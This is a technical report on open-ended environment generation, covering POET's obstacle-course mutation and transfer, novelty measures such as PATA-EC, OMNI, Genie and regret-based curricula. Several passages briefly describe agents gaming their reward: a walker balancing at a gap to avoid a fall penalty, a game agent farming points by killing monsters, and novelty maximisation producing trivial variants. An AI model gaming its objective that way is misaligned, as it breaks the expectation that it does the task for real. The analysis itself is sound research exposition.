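# Open-ended environment generation and the difficulty of measuring open-endedness

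## What open-ended environment generation is

Open-ended environment generation is a family of machine learning methods in which an algorithm keeps producing tasks for an AI agent to train on, with no fixed end point. Usually, people choose a problem, such as labelling photographs or playing Go, and researchers compete to build the algorithm that solves it best. In open-ended environment generation, an algorithm also supplies the problems. Researchers hope the agent will keep acquiring skills because it always has something new to learn.

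The word "open-endedness" has many competing definitions. In this report, it means the continued production of things that are new and still learnable, with no fixed end point. A program that prints random mazes forever doesn't meet this definition, because an agent that can already solve mazes learns nothing from each new one.

### A walker on an obstacle course

Most of this work belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, using a score as feedback. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) trains a two-legged walker to cross obstacle courses in a two-dimensional simulation, and is a useful example for introducing the field's terms.

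The walker is the agent, the learning system that acts. The course is the environment, which includes the ground with its gaps, stumps and stairs, the physics that makes the walker fall, and the scoring. At each step the agent receives an observation, here 24 numbers. Ten are distances from simulated laser rangefinders, and 14 describe the walker's body, such as the angle of its hull and whether its legs touch the ground. The agent responds with an action, four numbers that drive the motors in its hips and knees. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The walker's policy is a small neural network, and learning means changing the network's weights.

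The reward is a number that the environment returns after each step. Wang and colleagues set it at 130 times the distance moved forward, minus 5 times the change in hull angle, minus 0.00035 times the motor torque. A fall gives a reward of −100. An episode ends when the walker falls, finishes the course or reaches 2,000 steps. The return is the sum of an episode's rewards, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, write the expected return in general form as J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where θ is the network's weights, rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a number no larger than 1 that shrinks later rewards.

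An environment becomes a task once someone adds a goal and a way of telling whether the agent reached it. Wang and colleagues counted a course as solved when the walker reached the far end with a score of at least 230, a threshold they chose because walkers above it seemed reasonably efficient. An agent can increase its return without reaching the goal. On a course with wide gaps, a walker trained from scratch learned to stop at the first gap and balance there until time ran out, because it lost almost no points by standing still and would have lost 100 by falling.

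A curriculum is the order and mix of tasks on which an agent trains: flat ground, say, then low stumps, then higher ones.

### Why people want generated tasks

Hand-made tasks eventually stop being useful for training. An agent learns nothing more from a task it has mastered, and it learns little from one far beyond its abilities because every attempt fails. Jiang and colleagues extended this point from single environments to whole simulators. A simulator with adjustable settings may offer an enormous number of variations, but all of them lie within the domain its designers built. Jiang and colleagues use the running example of a virtual assistant that answers questions, buys products and hails cabs. If it is trained on one fixed set of tasks, it soon goes out of date as new products and events appear.

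If people kept writing the tasks themselves, they would have to know how hard each one is and which ones suit the agent at each stage of its training. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) considered this extremely difficult or even impossible when the space of tasks is vast.

A designer may also not know which tasks to write. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, gives the example of the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. A funder who rewarded engineers only for heating food faster would never have paid for radar. Researchers in this field call intermediate achievements stepping stones, and a stepping stone may look nothing like the final achievement.

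*POET* (Wang, Stanley and Clune, 2019), an account for general readers, describes a walker that learned to cross flat ground without fully standing up. The algorithm copied it onto a new course with stumps, where it learned to stand and jump. It then returned to the flat course, replaced the crouching walker and, with more training, reached a score of 349. Without such transfers, the crouching walker's score stalled at 309. Few designers would have thought to add stumps to produce a fast gait on flat ground.

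It is unclear how far this generalises. The stumps are a single episode that Wang and colleagues chose as an illustration, and inventions look unpredictable partly because people retell the surprising ones. Clune acknowledged that generating tasks with a particular goal in mind, which he called the target-task approach, can be useful when the agent has little left to learn. His argument for open-ended generation concerns distant goals.

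### The loop that most systems share

The systems differ a good deal in detail, but most follow the same loop. A generator proposes a task, a filter discards unsuitable ones, and the agent trains on what remains. A check then determines whether the agent succeeded. The results go into an archive of earlier tasks and agents, and the generator bases its next proposal on something in that archive.

No person approves each pass, so the decisions depend on scores, detectors and judges, all of which are measuring instruments. The table shows where they are used, with thresholds from POET as examples.

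| Step | What happens | Measuring instrument that decides |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The generator alters an old task or writes a new one | A score often decides which old tasks qualify; in POET a course qualifies once its walker scores 200 |
| Filter | Tasks that are too easy, too hard or too familiar drop out | A minimal criterion, or pass mark (in POET, a starting score from 50 to 300), together with a novelty score or a language model as judge |
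| Train | The agent practises | The reward shapes the policy; where tasks compete for training time, a further score may share it out |
| Check | The system decides whether the agent reached the goal | A success detector (in POET, the far end of the course and 230 points) |
| Store | Task and agent join the archive | Usually no new instrument: the earlier verdicts carry over |

The order varies. POET admits a course to its collection straight after the filter and trains a walker on it afterwards.

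A language model can do much of this work. In *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), the generator considers only a small batch of related tasks from the archive, because the model can't take in the whole archive at once. It produces a new task and the code for its environment. A model of interestingness, which is a language model instructed to judge whether people would find a task new and worthwhile, then compares the new task with the most similar ones in the archive. *OMNI-EPIC* includes this second judgment because language models can often evaluate a solution more easily than they can generate a good one.

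An error in one part of the loop affects the other parts. Suppose a success detector marks a course as solved when the walker merely fell over the finishing line. The course enters the archive, and the generator builds harder courses that depend on a skill no agent has. Zhang and colleagues connect the wider danger with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people turn it into a target. A system that maximises a novelty score can produce any number of trivial solutions that differ only superficially.

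### Where the idea came from

The idea came to machine learning from artificial life, a field whose researchers try to recreate life-like processes in software, hardware and chemistry. Biological evolution has kept producing new forms for billions of years, and nobody has made a simulation do the same. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) cites uses of the phrase "open-ended evolution" from 1991 and 1996. Researchers typically built a virtual world with features that seemed important in nature, let it run, and studied how long it kept generating new things and why it stopped. Two well-known examples are Tierra and Avida, both populated by computer programs that copy themselves. Researchers later shortened the name to "open-endedness". *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) explains that they had come to see that processes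 that are neither biological nor evolutionary in Darwin's sense could also keep producing new things.

POET grew out of several earlier search algorithms. One of them, novelty search, by Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, dropped the objective. It keeps an archive of past behaviours and selects the candidates whose behaviour differs most from those in the archive. In mazes where heading for the exit leads into a dead end, this worked better than rewarding progress towards the exit.

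Selecting for novelty alone does not favor agents that are good at anything. Quality-diversity algorithms, of which MAP-Elites is the best known, also select for performance by dividing the possible solutions into niches and keeping the best performer in each. If the niches for a walking robot are combinations of height and weight, the algorithm keeps the fastest robot it finds for each combination, such as tall and light or short and heavy. A design from one niche may replace the best performer in another if it does better there. Researchers call this goal switching, and the upright walker's return to the flat course is an example.

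All of this search still took place in a fixed world. Minimal criterion coevolution, by Jonathan Brant and Stanley, let the world change as well. A population of mazes evolves alongside a population of neural networks that try to solve them. A network may reproduce if it solves at least one maze, and a maze may reproduce if at least one network solves it. The mazes became more complex, but the rule didn't reward a network for getting better at a maze it had already solved. It also discarded every maze that no current network could solve, including those a network could have learned to solve with a little practice. Wang and colleagues designed POET to keep environments like these and train on them.

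In the same year Clune, one of POET's senior authors, placed this work in a larger programme to build an "AI-generating algorithm" that learns as much as possible by itself. He contrasted this with what he described as the usual manual approach to general AI, in which researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one and then have to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. The algorithm rests on three pillars: learned network architectures, learned learning algorithms, and the automatic generation of effective learning environments. He thought the environments were the least studied pillar and the hardest.

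In computer vision, programmers once wrote detectors for edges and textures by hand, but from about 2012 networks that learned their own features did better. Clune expected the same to happen to the design of AI as a whole. He also pointed to evolution, which shows that a simple process can produce human intelligence but gives little indication of how much computation an artificial version would need. Clune conceded that evolution used unfathomable amounts of computation and that nobody knows all the ingredients that made it work. He thought his approach was more likely than the manual one to succeed first, but he was highly uncertain.

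A small group of researchers did most of this early work. Stanley worked on novelty search, minimal criterion coevolution, POET and OMNI, and Lehman and Clune co-authored POET and OMNI. Much of the early evidence for the approach therefore comes from researchers who had already argued for it.

Work on environment generation has since broadened, and its terms are used more loosely. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, covers systems that generate practice tasks for agents built on language models. One of them, DreamGym, synthesises tasks that challenge the current policy and prioritises those whose reward is hardest to predict. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes training environments written as executable code and mentions that this could reduce manual task design. In *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula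 via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026), "open-ended" reinforcement learning means training without a predefined final objective, for any situation that may arise in a given domain. This requires less than the working definition, because the set of possible environments may have been fixed in advance.

### What POET, OMNI, Genie and DreamerV3 each do

These four names come up constantly in discussions of generated environments, and they do quite different jobs.

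POET repeatedly creates obstacle courses, selects which ones to keep and trains a walker on each, so a run produces both problems and solutions.

OMNI chooses the tasks that an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent trains on. It combines learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task, with a language model's classification of the task as interesting or boring. Zhang and colleagues divide the sampling weight of boring tasks by 1,000. One version of OMNI selects from a finite set of tasks, and another works in an infinite task space. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC, also writes the environments.

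Genie, a series of models from Google DeepMind, generates worlds but does not perform the rest of the loop. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) presents a model that turns a text prompt into a scene that a person or an agent can move through, at 24 frames a second and for a few minutes. The researchers tested it with SIMA, DeepMind's agent for three-dimensional virtual settings. They gave SIMA its goals, and Genie 3 simulated the result of each action without any information about those goals. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) announced the current version, with sound and more advanced physics, on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*, DeepMind counts training environments for robots and agents among the model's uses. One of Google's Gemini language models now plans the steps of a scene and checks frames while Genie renders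 the world, but planning a scene is different from setting an agent a goal and scoring its attempt.

DreamerV3, by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, learns to act in an environment it is given, with a reward, and generates no tasks. From its experience there, it trains a world model, a neural network that predicts what the environment will show next, given the agent's actions. It then improves its policy by practising inside those predictions. People confuse DreamerV3 with Genie because Genie is also a world model. But DeepMind built Genie to produce worlds for any user or agent, whereas DreamerV3's model is used only by the agent that learned it, and also predicts the reward.

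In principle, a task selector like OMNI's might set goals in Genie's worlds for a learner like DreamerV3, but checking whether the agent had achieved them would be difficult. POET's simulator stores the walker's position as a number, so a program can read off whether it reached the end of the course. Genie 3 generates its worlds frame by frame as images, so another program or a person has to look at the images and decide whether the agent succeeded.

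## How POET invents obstacle courses and solves them

POET starts with one flat course and one walker whose network has random weights. It keeps a list of pairs, each made up of a course and the walker that trains on it. Wang and colleagues capped the list at 20 active pairs. On every pass through its main loop, POET trains each walker a little on its own course. At set intervals it also creates new courses and tests whether a walker from one course would do better on another than the walker already there.

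### How a course produces new courses

POET describes a course with a handful of numbers. Stumps, gaps and steps each have a lower and an upper size limit, and the simulator picks each obstacle's size at random between them. POET stores the random seed with the course so it can rebuild the same ground later.

| Parameter | Value after the first mutation | Change at each later mutation | Maximum |
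|---|---|---|---|
| Stump height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 up or down | 5.0 |
| Gap width | 0.0 to 0.8 | 0.4 up or down | 10.0 |
| Step height | 0.0 to 0.4 | 0.2 up or down | 5.0 |
| Number of steps | 1 | 1 up or down | 9 |
| Surface roughness | random, up to 0.6 | random, up to 0.6 either way | 10.0 |

A round of reproduction works as follows:

1. POET scores each walker on its own course. A course may reproduce if its walker scores at least 200, which generally means the walker can reach the far end.
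2. POET picks a parent at random from the eligible courses and copies it with some or all of the parameters changed and a new seed. It repeats this until it has 512 children. Each child course receives a copy of its parent's walker.
3. The copied walker attempts the child course. POET discards the child if the score is below 50 or above 300.
4. POET ranks the remaining children by novelty. It treats each course's parameters as a point in space and takes the average distance from the child to its five nearest neighbours, among all the courses it has ever admitted.
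5. Starting with the most novel child, POET tries out the walkers from all the active courses and gives the child the best one. It then applies the 50-to-300 test again, because a course that was hard for the parent's walker may be trivial for another.
6. POET admits children until it reaches a fixed quota. If the list is now too long, it removes the oldest pairs. The retired courses stay in the archive for later novelty comparisons.

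Wang and colleagues describe the order of admission in two ways. Their pseudocode ranks the children by novelty, as above, which favours unfamiliar courses. But when they describe the experiment, they say the lowest-scoring children enter first if too many qualify, which favours hard courses. Anyone reproducing the results would therefore have to check the released code.

The 50-to-300 test gives a quick, rough estimate of whether a walker could learn the course. It does not establish that any walker can ever finish it. A course that no walker solves stays on the list until it becomes the oldest and is removed.

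The guess works fairly well for walkers because they earn reward at every step, so even a failed attempt yields an informative score. Dharna, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer Dynamics in Emergent Evolutionary Curricula*, studied PINSKY, a version of POET for two-dimensional video games, where scores are less informative. In one maze game, an agent could earn more by killing monsters than by winning, which required taking the key to the door. Many generated levels were also impossible, whereas walkers can cross most of the terrain that POET generates. PINSKY therefore uses a different minimal criterion. A level is too easy if an agent that acts at random can win it, and too hard if a planning program cannot.

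### How the walkers learn

Wang and colleagues trained the walkers with evolution strategies (ES), a method that improves a network by trying out random variations of it. The walker's network has two hidden layers of 40 units and just under 3,000 weights. Call the list of weights θ. In one ES step, the algorithm makes 512 copies of the network, adds different random noise to each and runs every copy on the course. It then estimates the direction in which to move the weights:

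g = (1/nσ) Σ E(θ + σεᵢ) εᵢ

Here n is 512, εᵢ is the noise in copy i, σ sets the size of the noise, and E is that copy's score. Noise that led to a high score counts for more in the sum, so θ moves towards the variations that did well. In practice the algorithm replaces raw scores with ranks, so a single extreme score can't dominate.

The noise size starts at 0.1 and shrinks to 0.01 as a walker trains on its course. When a new walker replaces it, POET resets the noise to 0.1, which widens the search again.

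ES only tries networks close to the current one, so a walker can get stuck with a mediocre gait if every small variation makes it worse, as happened to the crouching walker on flat ground. Transfer lets POET escape this by bringing in a walker that learned something quite different on another course.

In the original algorithm, POET tries the walkers from all the other active courses on each course. With 20 pairs of courses and walkers, each course has 19 other walkers to try. POET tests each of them twice, once as it is (a direct transfer) and once after a single ES step on the new course (a proposal transfer). If the best of these 38 candidates outperforms the course's current walker, a copy of that candidate replaces the current walker.

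Every proposal needs an ES step of 512 trial runs, so a full round of transfers among 20 pairs takes about 195,000 trial runs, as many as 19 rounds of ordinary training.

### One course, from flat ground to gaps and stumps

The first stages of this example come from the run with the crouching walker, for which Wang and colleagues published scores. The later stages are illustrative and follow the mutation rules in the table.

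At iteration 400, the walker on the flat course scored 298. This was above the 200 needed for a course to reproduce, and one of the flat course's children had small stumps. A copy of the walker often stumbled on the new course but still scored 207, within the required range of 50 to 300, so POET added the course to its list. By iteration 1,175, the score on that course had risen to 304.

Suppose the stumpy course now has a child with gaps up to 0.8 wide. The copied walker has never encountered a gap. A full crossing earns a little over 300 points and a fall loses 100, so POET will discard the child unless the walker gets roughly halfway before falling. If POET keeps the child, its walker must train until it scores 200 before the course can produce children with wider gaps or higher stumps.

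Wang and colleagues treated gaps of 6.0 and stumps of 2.4 as signs of a hard course. In the standard version of this simulation, the maximums are 3.0 and 2.0. Gaps widen by at most 0.4 per mutation, so it takes 13 increases to get from 0.8 to 6.0. Stumps need ten increases to get from 0.4 to 2.4. One mutation can change both, so the shortest route from the stumpy course takes 14 generations, including the one that introduced gaps. A real route would probably be longer, since mutations also make obstacles smaller.

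After creating a course that met two of the three criteria for difficulty (the third is roughness), POET took an average of 1,180 iterations to solve it. One illustrated course has rough ground, gaps of very different widths and stumps of various heights. POET's walker crossed it, but walkers trained from scratch on that course did not.

The walker at the end of such a line does not necessarily descend from the walker at the start. Each course has one parent, but its walker may have come from any course on the list and may have been replaced several times since.

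### Terrain drawn by small networks

POET can make stumps higher and gaps wider, but it can't invent a kind of obstacle that isn't in the table of parameters. *Enhanced POET* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) replaced the table with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small neural network that takes a horizontal position and outputs the height of the ground there. Running it along the whole course produces a landscape.

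The first CPPNs have no hidden units and usually draw flat or sloping ground. An algorithm called NEAT then mutates them by adjusting their weights and occasionally adding or removing units and connections. Different units apply different functions. A sine unit, for example, can produce a series of waves. The terrain tends to become more intricate as the networks grow, and in theory a large enough CPPN could draw any landscape with a single height at each position. It can't draw an overhang or a moving obstacle. The researchers expected even this world to run out of new courses that their walker could physically cross.

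### A stricter test for transfers

In three runs of the original POET, between 49% and 54% of roughly 19,000 replacement attempts per run succeeded. Wang and colleagues first presented this as a sign of how often transfer helps, but in the 2020 paper they suspected that many of the replacements were false positives. Training is noisy, and a transferred agent only had to beat the current agent's latest score, which might have been low by chance.

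The new rule compares the newcomer with the best of the resident's five most recent scores. Suppose these are 180, 195, 210, 188 and 192, and a newcomer scores 200. It would take over under the old rule because it beats the latest score, 192, but it fails under the new rule because the resident recently scored 210. A newcomer that passes then takes one ES step on the course and has to beat the same threshold again. Newcomers that fail the first test skip this step, which saves computation.

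The share of attempts that led to a replacement fell from 50.44% to 22.31%. POET still produced and solved courses of similar variety and difficulty, using 79.7% as much computation as before. This supports the suspicion that many of the earlier replacements were useless. The trial step still matters, because a version without it performed poorly.

### Novelty as a change in the ranking

CPPN terrain made novelty harder to score. The original POET could subtract one course's parameters from another's, but a CPPN's internal numbers don't describe the landscape directly, so the distance between two sets of them means little. Wang, Lehman and colleagues explain this in an account for general readers, also titled *Enhanced POET* (2020).

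The solution was to compare courses by their effect on the walkers. If a new course changes which walkers do well, it probably poses a new kind of challenge. Wang and colleagues give the example of a walker that keeps one leg raised, which comes last on flat ground because it wastes energy but first among high stumps.

They named the measure PATA-EC, for "Performance of All Transferred Agents Environment Characterization". POET calculates it in four steps:

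1. It runs every active and archived walker on the course.
2. It clips the scores at a lower and an upper limit, so that differences between outright failures, or between walkers that have already mastered the course, don't count.
3. It ranks the walkers and spreads the ranks evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.
4. It treats the resulting list of numbers as the course's position, and measures the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance to other courses. As before, novelty is the average distance to the five nearest.

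With five walkers, the rank values are −0.5, −0.25, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. The scores below are invented, and all fall within the clipping limits.

| Walker | Smooth hills | Jagged steps | Deep ruts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 (−0.5) | 60 (−0.5) | 280 (0.5) |
| B | 160 (−0.25) | 80 (−0.25) | 160 (−0.25) |
| C | 200 (0) | 100 (0) | 200 (0) |
| D | 240 (0.25) | 150 (0.25) | 240 (0.25) |
| E | 280 (0.5) | 230 (0.5) | 120 (−0.5) |

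The smooth hills and the jagged steps look very different, and every walker does worse on the steps. But the walkers rank in the same order on both courses, so the distance between the courses is 0.

On the deep ruts, the best and worst walkers trade places. A's and E's values each change by 1 and the others stay the same, so the distance from the smooth hills is √(1² + 1²) = √2, or about 1.41. Swapping only A and B would give about 0.35, and reversing the whole order would give about 1.58, the largest distance possible with five walkers.

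### What the ranking captures and misses

PATA-EC ignores cosmetic differences between courses. Slightly reshaping a hill doesn't make a course count as novel unless the change affects some walkers more than others. The measure also doesn't depend on specific features such as stumps or gaps, so in principle researchers could use it wherever they can score several agents on the same task.

PATA-EC also ignores some differences that matter. Jagged steps might call for a skill that none of the five walkers has yet, and learning that skill might be exactly what they need. But if the walkers all struggle in the usual order, PATA-EC does not count the steps as novel. Ranks also discard the size of a difference. Two adjacent walkers are equally far apart in the ranking whether they score 200 and 201 or 100 and 200, so a little noise can change the order and register as novelty.

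The result also depends on which walkers exist. If a sixth walker, F, comes first on the smooth hills and last on the jagged steps, the rank values are now 0.2 apart. Each of the original five moves by 0.2 between the two courses and F moves by 1, so the distance rises from 0 to √(5 × 0.2² + 1²), or about 1.10, even though neither course has changed.

This is partly intended, since a course is useful to POET if its current walkers perform differently on it. But very similar walkers are poor for measuring courses, and transfer can make walkers more similar by copying successful ones across the list. In practice, the walkers stayed different. When Wang and colleagues tested the walkers from the first 80 courses of one run on all 80, most were specialists, with limited success even on courses older than their own.

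Distances from different stages of a run aren't comparable either. With 40 walkers in the ranking, a complete reversal gives a distance of about 3.74 instead of 1.58. This doesn't matter when POET ranks a batch of children against each other, but a rising average distance would not by itself show that a run was becoming more inventive.

### What the runs cost

Wang and colleagues tested PATA-EC on the original stumps and gaps, where they could compare it with the hand-made measure. With PATA-EC, POET produced equally varied and difficult courses but needed 82.4% more computation, measured in ES steps. They considered this acceptable because they had designed the hand-made measure for that one setting and didn't expect any general measure to beat it. No such comparison exists for CPPN terrain, which has no hand-made measure.

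They tested the transfer rule that needs less computation separately. If the two effects multiply, the changes together would take about 45% more computation than the original algorithm for the same courses.

| | Original POET | Enhanced POET |
|---|---|---|
| Active pairs | 20 | 40 |
| Iterations | up to 25,200 | 60,000 |
| Processor cores | 256 | 750 |
| Running time | about 10 days | about 12 days |
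| Core-hours (calculated) | about 61,000 | about 216,000 |

The enhanced run used about 3.5 times as many core-hours, mostly because it trained twice as many walkers for more than twice as long. All of this computation went into training two-dimensional walkers with tiny networks, in a simulator that the researchers chose partly because it was fast.

POET needs so much computation that its results have been hard to check. In *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning* (2022), Nasir, Beukman and colleagues compared Enhanced POET with a version in which the walkers' own networks could also grow. They halved the number of active courses to 20 to save computation, but each run still took between 50,000 and 200,000 CPU-hours, so they ran each algorithm only twice. Their version kept solving new courses at a steady rate, while Enhanced POET with its usual network slowed after about 13,000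 iterations. They attributed the slowdown to the network's fixed size, which is plausible, but two runs are weak evidence. Versions of their algorithm with random transfers, or none, did poorly.

Other researchers have changed different parts of POET. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) applies the idea to robots whose bodies evolve along with their controllers. The original walker's fixed body had limited how wide a gap it could jump. According to the survey *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (2025), LLM-POET uses a language model instead of hand-made mutations and generates courses for soft robots. Another survey, *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), lists POET alongside regret-based methods, which generate levels that target an agent's weaknesses.

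## Choosing which tasks are worth training on

POET keeps a new course if a walker's first attempt on it scores between 50 and 300. Those limits suit one kind of walker and one scoring rule, and they don't show which of two acceptable courses would teach the walker more. Later systems score every task, usually by estimating how much the agent could still learn from it, and train the agent mainly on the highest-scoring tasks. OMNI also uses a language model to judge whether a task is worth learning.

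### Regret, learnability and learning progress

Regret is the gap between the best achievable return on a task and the return the agent gets:

Regret(π, e) = U(π*, e) − U(π, e)

Here e is the task, π is the agent's policy, π* is the best possible policy for that task, and U is the expected return. If the best possible walker scores 340 on a course and the current walker scores 200, the regret is 140.

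A task's learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the task. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) interpret p as the chance that an attempt gives the agent a success to learn from, and 1 − p as how much the agent could still improve. Learnability peaks at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. The formula comes from Georgios Tzannetos and colleagues, who showed for two simple learning settings that the task with the highest p(1 − p) offers the largest expected improvement at each training step.

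Learning progress is the recent change in the success rate. For OMNI, Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing method that keeps two running averages of the success rate, one of which reacts more slowly than the other:

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|

A task also scores highly when the agent is forgetting how to do it, because the formula ignores the sign of the change. The function f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p)) magnifies changes at low success rates, where learning is hardest. A rise from 0 to 0.1 counts as 0.5, while a rise from 0.9 to 1 counts as about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues also correct for luck before averaging. If random actions solve a task 20% of the time and the agent solves it 60% of the time, the corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.

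The table compares the three scores on some invented tasks. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so regret is the best possible success rate minus the agent's own.

| Task | Best possible success rate | Agent's success rate | Regret | Learnability | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Possible, but the agent never solves it | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half learned and improving | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | above 0 |
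| Nearly mastered, no longer improving | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calling a coin toss | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

An algorithm using any of the three scores would reject both the impossible task and the mastered one. The scores differ on the task that is possible but that the agent never solves, which has the highest regret in the table and zero learnability. The agent's record on this task is the same as its record on the impossible one, so an algorithm can tell them apart only if it has information that a solution exists.

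The coin toss has the highest possible learnability, although there is nothing to learn. Its true regret is 0, but a common shortcut estimates regret as the best return so far minus the average return, which gives 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues warn that regret-based methods may therefore favour tasks decided by chance. Learning progress works better because the agent's success rate doesn't change, although random variation in the measurements will keep the score slightly above 0.

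Random variation affects every score that relies on a success rate. Suppose an agent solves a task 5% of the time. In ten attempts, it has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. The other 60% of the time, the task looks impossible. A single success in ten gives an estimated learnability of 0.09, nearly twice the true value of 0.0475.

Picking the highest-scoring tasks from a large pool makes this worse. If an algorithm tried 5,000 tasks like this one ten times each, it would succeed three or more times on nearly 60 of them by luck. Each of those would get a learnability score of at least 0.21, close to the maximum.

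### Teachers that look for regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues introduced a training method based on regret. In unsupervised environment design (UED), a teacher algorithm chooses levels for a student agent. A level is one configuration of an environment, such as a maze with a specific wall layout.

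The curriculum depends on what the teacher maximises. If every level is worth the same to the teacher, it picks levels at random, which is called domain randomisation. If it tries to make the student fail, it tends to produce impossible levels. A teacher that maximises regret has no reason to produce impossible levels, because even a perfect agent would fail them and the regret would be 0. It has to find levels that the student could solve but doesn't.

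The student tries to minimise its regret while the teacher tries to maximise it. They reach a Nash equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only its own strategy. At that point the student must be able to solve every solvable level, provided that solving a level always gives at least as much reward as failing an unsolvable one. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) states this condition. The guarantee holds for true regret at equilibrium, but real training may neither use true regret nor reach equilibrium.

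True regret is rarely available because calculating it requires the best possible policy for each level, and an algorithm that had those policies would have little need to train the student. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, PAIRED, estimates regret with a second agent, called the antagonist, which attempts the same levels as the student, called the protagonist. The teacher's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's.

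If the antagonist solves a maze 80% of the time and the protagonist 30%, the estimated regret is 0.5. The teacher gets no reward for an impossible maze because both agents fail. But the estimate depends on the antagonist's skill, so the teacher also gets no reward for a difficult maze that neither agent has learned to solve, even though its true regret is 1.

Dennis and colleagues reported that PAIRED's agents learned more complex behaviour than agents trained with domain randomisation or with a teacher rewarded when the agent failed, and did better in new environments without further training. Later researchers found PAIRED's teacher hard to train because it makes a long series of decisions about where to put walls before receiving a single reward, which makes it hard to tell which decisions led to the reward. According to Mead and colleagues, such teachers also have difficulty keeping their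 levels varied, and methods that don't train a teacher generally do better.

The best known of these methods is prioritised level replay (PLR), by Minqi Jiang, Edward Grefenstette and Tim Rocktäschel. PLR generates levels at random, lets the agent attempt them and stores those with high scores. It then alternates between trying new levels and replaying stored ones, favouring levels that have high scores or that the agent hasn't seen for a while. A later algorithm, ACCEL, also creates levels by altering high-scoring old ones.

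PLR estimates regret from the agent's own attempts because it has no antagonist. Most versions use one of two formulas, both based on the agent's value function, a network that predicts how much return the agent will still collect from its current position.

- Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved on the level and subtracts the predicted value, averaged over the episode: (1/T) Σ (R_max − V(oₜ)).
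- Positive value loss (PVL) averages how much better the episode went than the value function predicted, and counts any disappointment as zero: (1/T) Σ max(Aₜ, 0). Here Aₜ is a weighted sum of the prediction errors from step t onwards.

Here V(oₜ) is the predicted value at step t and T is the length of the episode. Researchers have also tried other substitutes. *TRACED* (2025) mentions policy entropy, which measures how undecided the agent is between actions, and proposes a further approximation.

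An invented example shows how MaxMC can go wrong. An agent has mastered one maze and earns 1 there every time, but its value function predicts only 0.6 on average. The maze scores 0.4, although its true regret is 0. In another maze, which the agent has never solved, its best return is 0 and the value function predicts 0.1. That maze scores −0.1, although its true regret may be 1. PLR would store the maze that the agent has already mastered.

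### What the approximations measured

Rutherford and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. Their main environment was JaxNav, which simulates a wheeled robot steering around obstacles using laser range readings. They trained an agent with PLR and MaxMC, then collected 2,500 levels spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 1. The agent attempted each level again so they could compare its success rate with the level's scores.

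Rutherford and colleagues found that MaxMC and PVL scores both rose with the success rate, with correlations of 0.61 and 0.51. On a solvable level, regret falls as the agent succeeds more often, so these correlations should have been negative. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability, and PVL had only a weak one. The researchers suspected that the value function was the cause, since a robot that sees only its immediate surroundings can't easily predict how an episode will end. They didn't test this explanation directly, and the correlations come from one trained agent in one environment.

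In a second analysis, the researchers examined the levels each algorithm had stored during training, averaging over three runs. The algorithms included their own, Sampling for Learnability (SFL).

| Levels | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored by PLR with PVL | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Stored by PLR with MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Stored by ACCEL with PVL | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
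| Stored by ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Random levels tried by SFL | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Selected by SFL | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

PLR and ACCEL had filled their stores with levels that their agents could already solve. Those levels were even easier for their agents than random levels were for SFL's agent. The comparison is loose because the agents differ, but a filter that finds high-regret levels should select levels that are harder than random ones. Selection matters because most random levels were already easy for SFL's agent, with a median success rate of 0.99, while many of the rest were seldom or never solved, which lowered the mean to 0.69.

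SFL is simpler by comparison. At regular intervals, it draws several thousand random levels, runs the agent on them without training it, and estimates p for each. It then trains the agent on the levels with the highest p(1 − p), sometimes mixed with random ones. On JaxNav with one robot, SFL drew 5,000 levels and kept 100.

Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with PLR and domain randomisation in four settings, and with ACCEL in the first three:

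- JaxNav with one robot
- JaxNav with four robots
- Minigrid, a standard maze environment
- XLand-Minigrid, a grid world with three million combinations of rules and goals

They also designed a stricter test. Researchers usually test agents on a few hand-made levels, which may not represent the rest. In this test, each agent attempted thousands of random levels, then repeated those on which it did worst. The second attempt kept bad luck in the first round from distorting the result.

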